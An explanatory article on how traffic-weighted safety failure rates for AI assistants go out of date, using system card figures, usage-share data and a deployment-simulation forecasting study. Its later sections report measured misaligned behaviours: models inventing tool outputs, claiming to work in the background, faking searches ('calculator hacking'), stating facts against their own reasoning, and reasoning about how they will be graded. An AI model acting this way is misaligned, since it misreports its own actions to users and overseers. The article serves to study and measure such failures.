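# How traffic-weighted safety rates for AI assistants go out of date

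## What a traffic-weighted safety rate is and how it becomes outdated

A traffic-weighted safety rate is an estimate of how often an AI assistant responds unsafely in real use. An assistant such as ChatGPT almost never produces anything harmful when a user wants a spreadsheet formula, but it fails much more often when someone tries to make it fail. The failure rate on a list of test prompts therefore depends heavily on the mix of requests the tester chose. A traffic-weighted rate instead weights each kind of request by its share of deployment traffic, the requests that real users and programs send to a released assistant.

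To compute the rate, an analyst first sorts traffic into request groups, such as coding help, medical questions or attempted misuse (survey statisticians would call them strata). The shares of traffic that fall in each group at a given time make up the request mix. In the calculation each group *k* has a weight *w_k*, the share of traffic that the analyst assigns to it, and a group failure rate *r_k*, the fraction of its requests to which the assistant responds unsafely. A grader, usually another model or a classifier, labels the responses as safe or unsafe. The overall rate is the sum

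R = Σ w_k r_k

with weights that add up to 1. Since unsafe responses are rare, R is easier to read as failures per 100,000 requests.

An invented assistant that receives three groups of requests illustrates the arithmetic. The "sensitive" group contains honest questions about risky subjects, such as drug doses or self-harm. The "attacks" group contains mostly jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make an assistant give help that its developer trained it to refuse.

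| Request group | Weight | Group failure rate | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 98% | 0.01% | 9.8 |
| Sensitive requests | 1.9% | 1% | 19.0 |
| Attacks | 0.1% | 30% | 30.0 |
| All traffic | 100% | | 58.8 |

Just over half of the failures come from attacks, which make up one request in a thousand, and a sixth come from ordinary requests, which make up nearly all of the traffic.

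The weights in the table come from traffic the analyst drew during a set period, the sampling window. The failure rates come from the prompts and the version of the assistant that the analyst tested. R describes that window, so anyone who quotes it three months later is assuming that nothing important has changed since.

### A published case

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has a table of results on "representative prompts" that comes close to the definition above. Before the release, OpenAI took deidentified conversations broadly representative of recent traffic to the previous model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. It had the new model replace the assistant's last reply in each conversation with its own, then labelled the new replies automatically. OpenAI later used the name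 "deployment simulation" for this method of replaying recent user conversations with an unreleased model to forecast its failure rates.

The table lists no weights because random sampling already represents each group roughly in proportion to its share of traffic. If an analyst draws *n* conversations at random, *n_k* of them from group *k*, and finds *f_k* failures in that group, the overall fraction of failures is Σ f_k / n, which equals Σ (n_k / n)(f_k / n_k). The first factor estimates the group's weight and the second estimates its failure rate. A representative sample therefore estimates R without anyone having to name the groups. But an outsider cannot see which groups the failures came from or recompute the rate for a different mix of traffic.

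OpenAI reports the percentage of outputs that do not violate a policy. The figures below convert these percentages to violations per 100,000 outputs.

| Policy category | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking, replaying GPT-5.2 traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| Sexual | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 0.9 |
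| Hate | 27.1 | 20.1 |
| Mental health | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| Self-harm | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Violence | 10.8 | 13.3 |

The published harassment figure for GPT-5.4 Thinking is 99.9534%. This means OpenAI expected 0.0466% of the model's outputs, about one in 2,150, to break its harassment policy if people kept sending the kinds of conversations they had been sending to GPT-5.2 Thinking. The figure covers the model without OpenAI's other safeguards. With those in place, OpenAI expected a lower rate of violations in production.

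The table's rows are kinds of failure, not kinds of request. A harassing reply could come from a role-play, a request for a joke or a deliberate attack. One reply can break two policies, so the total of 181 for GPT-5.4 Thinking is only an upper limit on the share of outputs that break any of them. The table has no sample sizes or error margins, and at rates near 1 in 100,000, a handful of flagged replies could decide whether a category seems to improve or get worse. The zero for extremism most likely means only that the sample contained no violations, so the true rate could be above zero.

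The same card shows how much the weighting matters. OpenAI also ran the model on "challenging prompts", a test mix (the set of prompts in a safety test, with the proportion that each request group takes up) built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. On these prompts, GPT-5.4 Thinking avoided harassment violations 79.0% of the time, a failure rate of 21%, or about 450 times the rate on representative prompts. The new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on the challenging harassment prompts (79.0% against 81.0%) and slightly better on the representative ones, but both differences are too small to support a conclusion. A reader who wants to know how often users will meet a harassing reply needs the results on representative prompts, since OpenAI states that error rates on the challenging prompts are not representative of average traffic.

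OpenAI warned that the estimates in the representative table "reflect a particular point in time". It said they are imperfect because production traffic and its own processing and evaluation pipelines drift over time, and because the full range of production contexts is hard to reconstruct. The table gives numbers to four decimal places, but OpenAI used the results mainly to check for large regressions, which is probably the right use.

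### What became of the table and the warning

OpenAI kept the estimate in its next two main system cards but changed its form each time. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) replaced the table with a chart and used replayed GPT-5.4 Thinking traffic. In its worked example, graders would mark about 56 of every 100,000 conversation turns as potential harassment violations. OpenAI repeated the drift warning almost word for word. It added that the pipeline was still experimental and its estimates were sometimes significantly biased, since replayed GPT-5.4 Thinking conversations gave different rates from the original production data.

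By July, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI was presenting the exercise as a forecast, called deployment simulation, and it covered only Sol, the largest of three new models. OpenAI said the forecasts correlate highly with production outcomes, but still warned, more briefly than before, of drift in the traffic and in the simulation pipeline. It put the median factor error of the replaying step at 1.2x. Factor error is the larger of forecast over outcome and outcome over forecast, so 2x means the forecast was either double or half the outcome. OpenAI also described its sample more exactly than before. It sampled uniformly from ChatGPT conversations that were not multimodal and whose users allow their data to be used for model improvement. The weights therefore describe only part of the traffic, and the result would miss any differences in what people ask for if they send images or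 opt out of data sharing.

The reported harassment rate was 46.6 per 100,000 turns in March, 56 in April and 8.6 in July, but the drop almost certainly doesn't reflect a dramatic improvement in the models. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the same simulation, the only statistically significant changes were a rise in sexual content and a fall in disallowed mental health responses, with no significant change in harassment. OpenAI also cautioned that it had changed the pipeline so much that its new rates for GPT-5.5 were not comparable with those in the April card. Most of the apparent sixfold fall must therefore come from changes in measurement or traffic, and outsiders can't tell how much comes from each.

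After July, OpenAI's main release documents no longer include the estimate. Its August update on GPT-5.6 listed only the challenging prompts under disallowed content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, and its appendix on the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna also use challenging prompts for their content categories and give no estimate on representative ChatGPT traffic. The card still includes a simulation of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour in the simulation, or 63 per 100,000 tasks, against 73 flags for GPT-5.6 Sol. The caveat on this result concerns the gap between internal and external use. OpenAI discusses drift over time elsewhere in the card, where it found that models reasoned about how they would be graded more often in this traffic than in its earlier measurement for GPT-5.6,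 and took this as a sign that the conversations had shifted.

### Splitting a change in the rate

The harassment figures show why a bare change in R is hard to interpret. With the weights and group failure rates in hand, an analyst can take the change apart. Write Δw_k and Δr_k for the changes in group *k* between two measurements, and let w_k and r_k stand for the old values. Then

ΔR = Σ r_k Δw_k + Σ w_k Δr_k + Σ Δw_k Δr_k

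The first sum is the change in R due to the new weights, with failure rates held at their old values. Suppose the share of attacks in the three-group example doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the share of ordinary requests falls from 98% to 97.9%. Attacks now contribute 60 failures per 100,000, sensitive requests still contribute 19, and ordinary requests contribute just under 9.8. R rises by about half, from 58.8 to 88.8, although the assistant is as safe as before on every kind of request.

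The second sum is the effect of changed failure rates at the old weights. If the mix stays the same and a better jailbreak raises the failure rate on attacks from 30% to 45%, R rises by 15, to 73.8. Failure rates can also change because the developer updates the model, or because users start asking harder questions within a group whose share is constant. Traffic drift means any change over time in the request mix or in the content of requests within a group, whatever the cause. It therefore includes the harder questions but not a new model version, which changes the failure rates without changing the traffic, or a new grader, which changes only the measured rates. OpenAI's March table holds the traffic fixed by design, because both columns use GPT-5.2 conversations, so the drop in harassment from 55.9 to 46.6 belongs to the second sum, apart from any error introduced by the replaying.

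The third sum is nonzero only when a group's weight and failure rate both change. If attacks double and also succeed 45% of the time, R becomes 118.8, a rise of 60. The doubled share accounts for 30 of that rise, the better jailbreak for 15, and the third sum for the remaining 15, because the extra attacks also succeed more often. An analyst who updated only the weights would report 88.8, and one who updated only the failure rates would report 73.8. This combination is realistic because attackers who find a method that works have a reason to use it more. Adversary adaptation, a change in attackers' methods or volume in response to the defences they meet, can move both the weight and the failure rate in the same direction.

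None of the three sums correctly handles a kind of request that did not exist when the analyst drew up the groups. Suppose the assistant gains the ability to act inside a user's email account. Such requests soon make up 0.5% of traffic, replacing ordinary requests, and the assistant handles 5% of them unsafely. They add 25 failures per 100,000 requests, which raises the true rate from 58.8 to about 83.8. But the classifier that sorts traffic has no group for them. If it counts them as ordinary requests, the weights don't change, and the analyst will keep reporting 58.8 as long as the group failure rates come from old test prompts. Retesting the ordinary group on fresh traffic would show its failure rate rising from 0.01% to about 0.035%, but someone would have to read the failures to find out why.

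A residual group for requests that fit nowhere else gives some protection, because its share of traffic limits how much those requests can add to the overall failure rate. If the group's own failure rate hasn't been measured, it could add anything from zero to that full share. With 0.5% of traffic unclassified, that is up to 500 failures per 100,000 requests, more than eight times the total in the example. A real figure near that limit is unlikely, but the analyst has no measurement to rule it out.

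### Which movements matter

When a share δ of traffic moves from group *a* to group *b* and the failure rates stay the same, R changes by δ(r_b − r_a). Drift therefore changes R in proportion to the difference in failure rate between the groups that grow and those that shrink. Suppose the ordinary group in the example consists of coding help and writing help, each with a failure rate of 0.01%.

| Movement in the mix | Traffic moved | Change in failures per 100,000 |
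|---|---|---|
| Writing help to coding help | 20 points | 0 |
| Ordinary to sensitive requests | 1 point | +9.9 |
| Ordinary requests to attacks | 0.1 point | +30.0 |

In the first row, a fifth of all traffic changes subject and the safety rate R stays the same. R rises by half in the last row, where only one request in a thousand changes type. A measure of drift that only adds up how much traffic has moved would rank these cases in the wrong order.

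A change in a group's failure rate, by contrast, matters more when the group makes up a larger share of traffic, because the rate is multiplied by that share. A rise of 0.01 percentage points across ordinary requests adds 9.8 failures per 100,000, about as much as a rise of ten percentage points among attacks. An analyst therefore has to track the shares of the small, dangerous groups and the failure rates of the large, safe ones. Both are hard to measure because they require counting rare events.

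The same arithmetic shows how precise the weights must be. In the example, an analyst can misplace about 0.6 percentage points of traffic between ordinary and sensitive requests and still keep R within 10% of its true value. Between ordinary requests and attacks, the limit is 0.02 points, a fifth of the attack group's share. Errors in how ordinary traffic is split between coding and writing don't affect R as long as the two are equally safe.

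## How much the request mix changes, and what changes it

The request mix of a large assistant can change by several percentage points in a weekend and by about twenty in a year. Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI and from Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude. Both companies sort requests by task or purpose rather than risk, so their figures show how fast traffic changes but give only indirect evidence of how the changes affect a safety rate.

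### ChatGPT since 2024

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. A language model classified one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025, using up to ten earlier messages as context to judge whether the message was likely to be part of someone's job. The sample covers logged-in adults on personal plans and excludes deleted conversations, banned accounts and people who opt out of model training.

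Total traffic grew almost sixfold over the same year, from 451 million messages a day to 2.6 billion. Work messages more than tripled, but their share fell from 47% to 27% because everything else grew faster. The share of dangerous requests can fall in the same way. Suppose that in the three-group example the number of attacks stays constant while total traffic grows as ChatGPT's did. The share of attacks drops from 0.1% to 0.017%, and the safety rate improves from 58.8 to about 34 failures per 100,000 requests, even though attackers get as many unsafe answers as before.

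Chatterji and colleagues attribute most of the move away from work to people changing how they used ChatGPT, rather than to newcomers using it differently from early adopters. When they grouped users by sign-up date, later cohorts sent a larger share of non-work messages, but the share also rose within each cohort, and the earliest users followed nearly the same path as everyone else. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which follows a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026, fits this finding. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first weeks. An analyst who updates the weights only for new sign-ups would therefore miss most of this kind of drift.

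OpenAI now publishes monthly shares under the name Signals. Its *Signals individual data* covers the personal plans, including the cheaper Go plan, from July 2024 to September 2026. For the first version, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages a month with the same prompts as Chatterji and colleagues, which makes the two sets of figures easier to compare than most. However, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) gives no percentage for the balance between work and other use, stating only that it continued "in line with past trends" in the first quarter. That suggests the move away from work had not reversed, but the non-work share could have kept climbing or begun to level off.

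### Claude since November 2025

The best comparison for Claude is in the March edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), which compares conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 with a sample from November 2025. Over those three months, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer product, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. If the remaining conversations were all for work, work made up 46% of both samples.

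Anthropic offers two explanations. Students in some countries were on winter break during the February sample, and a rise in sign-ups from around February brought in more casual users. The drop in coursework alone would have left the same number of personal conversations in a smaller total, raising their share to 38%. By this rough estimate, it accounts for about three of the seven points. New users are a plausible cause of the other four, since people with the newest accounts devoted 44% of their conversations to personal use, against 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. The part of the change that comes from the school calendar should reverse when term starts.

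Coding also moved, mostly from one product to another. Developers can send requests to Claude from their own programs through its API (application programming interface), and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, makes up a large part of that traffic. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. In ChatGPT's chat product, technical help similarly dropped from 12% of messages to around 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had moved to the API and to coding agents. A safety rate weighted only by chat traffic would give coding less weight even though it was growing in other products.

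The move from chat to agents also changes what counts as a request. Anthropic notes that Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. If a job that used to take one conversation now takes fifty calls, its weight in a per-request rate rises about fiftyfold, even though the programmer wanted the same thing. Anyone who combines chat and agent traffic in one rate has to decide whether to count calls, conversations or finished tasks, and keep to that choice.

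### A single number for the distance between two mixes

Total variation distance summarises how far apart two mixes are. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in the groups' shares:

TV = ½ Σ |w′_k − w_k|

Here w_k is a group's old share and w′_k its new one. The sum is halved because it counts each shift twice, once in the group that gains traffic share and once in the group that loses it. The result is the smallest share of traffic that would have to change groups to turn the old mix into the new one.

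The topic shares that Chatterji and colleagues report for ChatGPT allow a worked example.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% | −12 |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% | 0 |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% | +10 |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% | −7 |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% | +5 |
| Everything else | 7% | 11% | +4 |

The last row, the remainder, covers self-expression and messages that fit no other topic. The absolute changes add up to 38, and the distance is half that, 19 points. Nearly a fifth of ChatGPT's traffic would have to change topic to turn the first mix into the second. The published shares are rounded, so the true distance could be a point or two higher or lower.

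How much the mix appears to change depends heavily on how the analyst groups the requests. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by whether the user was asking for information, asking ChatGPT to do something, or expressing a view or feeling. That split went from roughly 46%, 46% and 8% in July 2024 to 51.6%, 34.6% and 13.8% in late June 2025, a distance of about 11 points. Sorting by work and non-work gives a distance of 20 points over almost the same year. Merging groups can hide movement but can't create it, so coarse groups tend to make traffic look more stable than it is. The seven-point distance between Claude's November and February mixes was measured on three broad groups, so it is weak evidence of whether Claude's traffic changes faster or slower than ChatGPT's.

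### What moves the mix

New product features have had the clearest effect on the request mix. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT new image-generation abilities in spring 2025, the share of multimedia messages spiked in April, then fell back to a level well above the old one. Over the full year it rose from 2% to just over 7%. A traffic sample from March would have given image requests too little weight for the months that followed, and a sample from the April peak would have given them too much.

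OpenAI released another image model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April 2026. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia has since risen to 7.8% of messages and is the fastest-growing use. This is weaker evidence about the effect of a launch, because OpenAI gives no figure for the weeks just before the release. It also says that multimedia use had been climbing all year, so the release can't account for the whole rise. The new share is less than a percentage point above the mid-2025 share. OpenAI did not report how many of the image requests were harmful in either year, and the multimedia share would rise in the same way whether more people were trying to make abusive pictures of classmates or turning their pets into cartoons.

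Changes in who uses an assistant are easier to document than their effect on the request mix. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the share of users with typically feminine first names, among those whose names could be classified, rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that users with typically feminine names ask relatively more often for writing help and practical guidance, while those with typically masculine names ask relatively more often for technical help, information and multimedia. This shift alone should have raised the share of requests for writing, but that share fell by a third.

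OpenAI reports that people over 35 sent a larger share of messages in almost every country in the year to mid-2026, with gains of more than ten percentage points in France and Czechia. Older users, at least up to 65, send a higher proportion of work messages, so an ageing user base should shift the mix back towards work. Yet in the 2025 data, use had become less work-related in every age group, so changing habits seem to have outweighed the change in population for ChatGPT. In Claude's February figures, new users account for more of the change, but those figures cover a much shorter period.

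OpenAI reports that by June 2026, over half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. No starting figure has been published to compare this with. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in share since July 2023. A large percentage increase can still be small in percentage points. If a language triples from 0.1% to 0.3% of requests and the assistant fails 1% of the time in it, the overall failure rate rises by only about 2 per 100,000 requests. OpenAI's figures are also shares of users, while traffic weights require shares of requests. The two differ if speakers of some languages send more requests per person than others.

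People in different countries ask for different things and adopt assistants at different rates. More than 10% of messages from Brazil and Colombia are multimedia, compared with 7.8% worldwide, so growth in Latin America would raise the global share of image requests even if nobody changed their habits. OpenAI reported that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Claude's use instead became slightly more concentrated between Anthropic's last two samples, as the 20 countries with the heaviest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%. A developer therefore can't safely use another assistant's geographic trend to update its own weights.

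OpenAI and Anthropic don't measure the effect of a news event in any of these publications, and the closest case they report is a tax deadline. In the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic reports that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before Americans' tax returns were due, as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. Unlike a news story, a deadline is known in advance, but the case shows how much the frequency of a topic can change in a few days.

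It also shows how much the failure rate depends on the sampling window. Suppose a news story did the same to the sensitive group in the three-group example, multiplying its share by eight for two days while total traffic stayed level. On those days the assistant would produce about 190 failures per 100,000 requests instead of 58.8. The rate would average 96 over a one-week window that included both days, and 68 over a 30-day window. Each figure is correct for its period. Someone deciding how many human reviewers to have on call needs the two-day rate, while someone comparing two models over a quarter would do better with a longer window.

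### Trends, seasons and sudden jumps

The tax spike, the school holidays and the move away from work all change the weights, but each needs a different response. The move away from work is a trend, so existing weights become steadily less accurate. ChatGPT's non-work share rose by 20 percentage points in twelve months, or about 1.7 points a month if the rise was even. At that rate, weights would be off by about five points after one quarter. An analyst can project the trend forward for a while, but should check it against fresh traffic because the rate may change.

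Seasonal changes in the request mix eventually reverse. The earlier editions of Anthropic's index each used about seven days of traffic, which was enough to cover a weekend but not a school year. For the June edition, Anthropic switched to sampling conversations continuously, so it could measure patterns by day and hour. In the chat product and Cowork, an Anthropic product for longer tasks, personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. If every day had the same amount of traffic, the weekly average would be about 39%. A Monday-to-Friday sample would therefore understate personal use by around four points, more than half of the rise Anthropic found between November and February.

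Topics that grow at weekends include emotional support, medical questions and investment advice, while business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks shrink. This shift probably bears more directly on safety than any other in these reports, because emotional support and medical questions would largely fall into the sensitive group. Anthropic doesn't say how many points they gain, but each point adds 9.9 failures per 100,000 in the three-group example, so even a modest weekend effect could be visible in the rate.

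The patterns within a day are just as regular. Requests for recipes are 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. local time as on average, people ask for news at about 7 a.m., and questions about sleep peak at around 5 a.m. A sample from a few office hours will contain too much email drafting and too few of the questions people ask when they can't sleep. Sampling whole cycles avoids this problem. This is easy for a day or a week, but the school year requires twelve months of data. Until those data are available, the best substitute is to compare a period with the same period a year earlier, or at least to avoid treating a holiday sample as typical.

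A sudden jump in the request mix makes the old weights wrong immediately, and they stay wrong until the next sample. After a launch, the analyst needs a new sample straight away and a second one after the initial spike has passed, because a launch can cause both a temporary spike and a lasting rise, as the 2025 image release did. Two samples taken months apart, such as Anthropic's from November and February, can't show whether a change was a jump or a trend. Even with frequent samples, the analyst needs a statistical test to tell a small jump from chance.

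### Why task shares don't convert into safety rates

Since the effect on R depends on which groups gain and lose traffic, total variation distance can only set an upper limit on it. If the failure rate of each group stays the same, the change in R can be no larger than the distance multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest group failure rates:

|ΔR| ≤ TV × (r_max − r_min)

Applying the failure rates from the three-group example to ChatGPT's 19 points shows how little an analyst can learn from this limit. If all 19 points moved from ordinary to sensitive requests, R would rise by 188 failures per 100,000. If they moved to attacks instead, it would rise by about 5,700. The larger increase is absurdly high for ChatGPT, but the published topic shares alone can't rule it out, because attacks are not one of the topics.

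Each task category contains both safe and dangerous requests. "Computer programming", for example, covers both homework and malware. Chatterji and colleagues place health and self-care under practical guidance, together with tutoring, how-to advice and brainstorming. Practical guidance stayed at 29% all year, but health questions could have replaced tutoring within it. That shift would matter for a safety rate, but the table would show no change.

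Chatterji and colleagues also excluded banned accounts and deleted conversations from their samples, for good reasons, mainly privacy. OpenAI bans some accounts because of what their owners ask for, and people may be more likely to delete conversations they want no one to see, so attacks are probably rarer in the samples than in deployment traffic. The samples also leave out under-18s, the users many developers worry most about giving unsafe answers to.

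Limited precision is another obstacle. In the first version of Signals, OpenAI added random noise to its counts to protect privacy and rounded each share to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. That is precise enough for a topic such as writing, but if OpenAI published the share of attacks this way, a figure of 0.1% could mean anything from 0.05% to 0.15%. In the three-group example, that range corresponds to 15 to 45 failures per 100,000 from attacks alone.

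Measurement methods also change along with the traffic, as they did for OpenAI's harassment figures. Personal use was 42% in Anthropic's March edition and a weekly average of about 39% in its June edition. Between the two, Anthropic began to sample continuously and to count Cowork conversations together with chat. Either change could account for the three-point drop, so it may not reflect a shift back towards work. Running the old and new methods on the same traffic would show how much the change in method affects the figure.

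## How far safety forecasts from older traffic miss

Measuring how wrong a safety rate becomes as its traffic ages requires comparing a forecast made from old traffic with a count of the failures that followed. Topic shares can't show this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made the comparison at OpenAI for the reasoning models that ChatGPT used between August 2025 and March 2026. Their typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, but the age of the traffic explains little of that error.

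### How the replay works

The method is the deployment simulation used for the estimates in OpenAI's system cards. The researchers pick user messages uniformly at random, keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix), and have the new model reply. GPT-5 Thinking, given a fixed prompt for each kind of failure, grades only the new reply, and the share of flagged replies is the forecast. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model to measure the outcome.

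The study tracks 20 categories of failure. Eleven are the kinds of disallowed content in OpenAI's March system card, such as harassment and hate. The other nine are forms of misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to be working in the background. In one of these, "calculator hacking", the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

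About 1.3 million conversations went into the analysis.

| Release | Dates of the conversations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | 700,000 |

Each forecast used prefixes from the previous release. The GPT-5.4 forecast therefore used conversations 40 to 105 days older than the ones it was meant to predict, and the midpoints of the two periods were about ten weeks apart. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the newest prefixes were only a day or two older than the first outcomes.

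Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT traffic from users who opt out of model training, OpenAI employees and Enterprise accounts, along with Temporary Chats and any conversation with a file attached. They also excluded the API and, except in a separate experiment, Codex. The forecasts and outcomes both come from this filtered traffic, so their agreement doesn't show whether it resembles the rest.

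Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered them on 6 March, improved the replay after the release, and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were reconstructed after the fact.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The study measures accuracy mainly by factor error, which is forecast divided by outcome or outcome divided by forecast, whichever is larger. A rate of zero would make this infinite, so the researchers replace each rate with (K + ½)/(N + 1), where *K* is the number of failures among *N* replies. A category with no failures in 200,000 replies then counts as having 0.25 failures per 100,000.

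OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median factor error of 1.5x across the three releases. The 60 forecasts and outcomes have a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high largely because common failures stayed common and rare ones stayed rare, which anyone could have predicted from the previous model's record.

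The harder comparison is therefore with a persistence forecast, which assumes that each of the previous model's real failure rates will stay the same. These are some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Outcome | Simulation | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
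| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

Simulation came closer than persistence in only 11 of the 20 categories. The median error for both methods, calculated from the published rates, is a factor of about 1.5.

For their registered test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* by its negative log-likelihood per reply:

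score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better, and the score is lowest when the forecast equals the observed rate K/N. Simulation's average score was slightly worse than persistence's, and the test of whether simulation was better gave a p-value of 0.66. This result doesn't support the claim that simulation is better, though it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good either. Earlier versions of the forecast also failed this test, with p-values of 0.64 in March and 0.20 in April. The p-value rose after April because the team corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts, which it had entered as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that had favoured simulation.

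A few common failures determine the result of this test. In its scoring, a twofold miss on a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies counts about sixty times as much as a twofold miss on one that occurs five times. Simulation would have had the better average if the test had excluded fabricated facts, a category in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. OpenAI later warned in the GPT-5.5 card that its process for removing personal details may produce false positives in that category. If the test had instead excluded lying about tools, simulation would have done much worse. The result depends too much on individual categories to show which method is better.

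Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better when rates changed a lot. It beat persistence in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5x, and in only 3 of the other 9. But the grouping itself favours simulation in the first group, where a persistence forecast is always off by at least 1.5x, and persistence in the second, where it is always off by less. Nobody knows before a release which group a category will end up in.

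Simulation has a clearer advantage in predicting whether a failure will become more or less common, which persistence does not predict. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5x, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases across the three releases. The exception was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Across all 20 categories, it was right for 84% of changes of this size. For smaller changes in disallowed content, it was right in 8 of 14 cases, about the same as chance.

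Results from OpenAI's challenging prompts gave the right direction in 7 of the same 13 cases. Three of the six misses were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the results couldn't indicate a direction. The researchers also estimated rates from the challenging-prompt results by fitting a line for each category through the results for three earlier models. Simulation was more accurate than these estimates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the estimates after seeing the outcomes.

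Simulation did not improve the forecast of the overall rate this time. The 11 disallowed-content rates added up to 312 per 100,000 replies after release, while simulation had forecast 222 and persistence 242. Replies that break two policies count twice in these totals, but the comparison still roughly holds. Simulation was too low in 8 of the 11 categories. For harassment, the revised forecast of 36.5 was further from the outcome than the 46.6 in the March system card.

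An analyst can combine the two methods by multiplying the old model's real rate by the proportional change that simulation predicts. This adds information about the new model, which persistence lacks, to a rate measured in real use, though any errors from the replay can still affect the predicted change. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1. Applying the same proportional rise to the real rate of 17.8 gives 31.2, which is closer to the outcome of 39.0 than either method alone. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with the necessary figures, the combined method has a median factor error of about 1.25x, compared with 1.5x for simulation and 1.35x for persistence. Nine categories from one release are too few to establish the method, and the calculation uses outcomes that are already known, but an analyst could easily register the combined forecast in advance next time.

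### Old traffic or an imperfect replay

A forecast can miss because users now send different requests or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Let *F* be the forecast from GPT-5.2's prefixes, *S* the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's own prefixes, and *O* the real rate. Then

F/O = (F/S) × (S/O)

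F/S measures the error from using older prefixes, since F and S come from the same model and test environment. S/O measures the error from the test environment, since S and O both come from GPT-5.4 and its own traffic. If F is 10, S is 20 and O is 40, each error is a factor of two and the forecast is too low by a factor of four. If O is 10 instead, the forecast matches O, but only because the two errors cancel.

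The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the largest error would have been about 2.5x. The simulation forecast calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000, but it occurred at 35.2, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in that error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a replay system that generated replies differently from the one serving real users, and they have since fixed this. OpenAI's July card put the median error of the replaying step at 1.2x, which suggests that the fix helped.

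In the worst of 20 categories, prefixes about ten weeks old led to a forecast error of about 2.5x. This is the study's most useful number for anyone deciding how far to trust an old sample, but it comes from a single release. The error also reflects more than a change in what people ask, because old prefixes often contain replies by GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4 might behave differently when it continues another model's conversation. Chance matters too for the rarest failures, since the calculator-hacking forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 represents about three flagged replies in a replay of 200,000 conversations.

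A replay can look realistic and still give a badly wrong rate. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell real use from tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but recognised conventional test suites almost every time. A replayed conversation can look like real use even if the browser tool behaves differently than it does for users.

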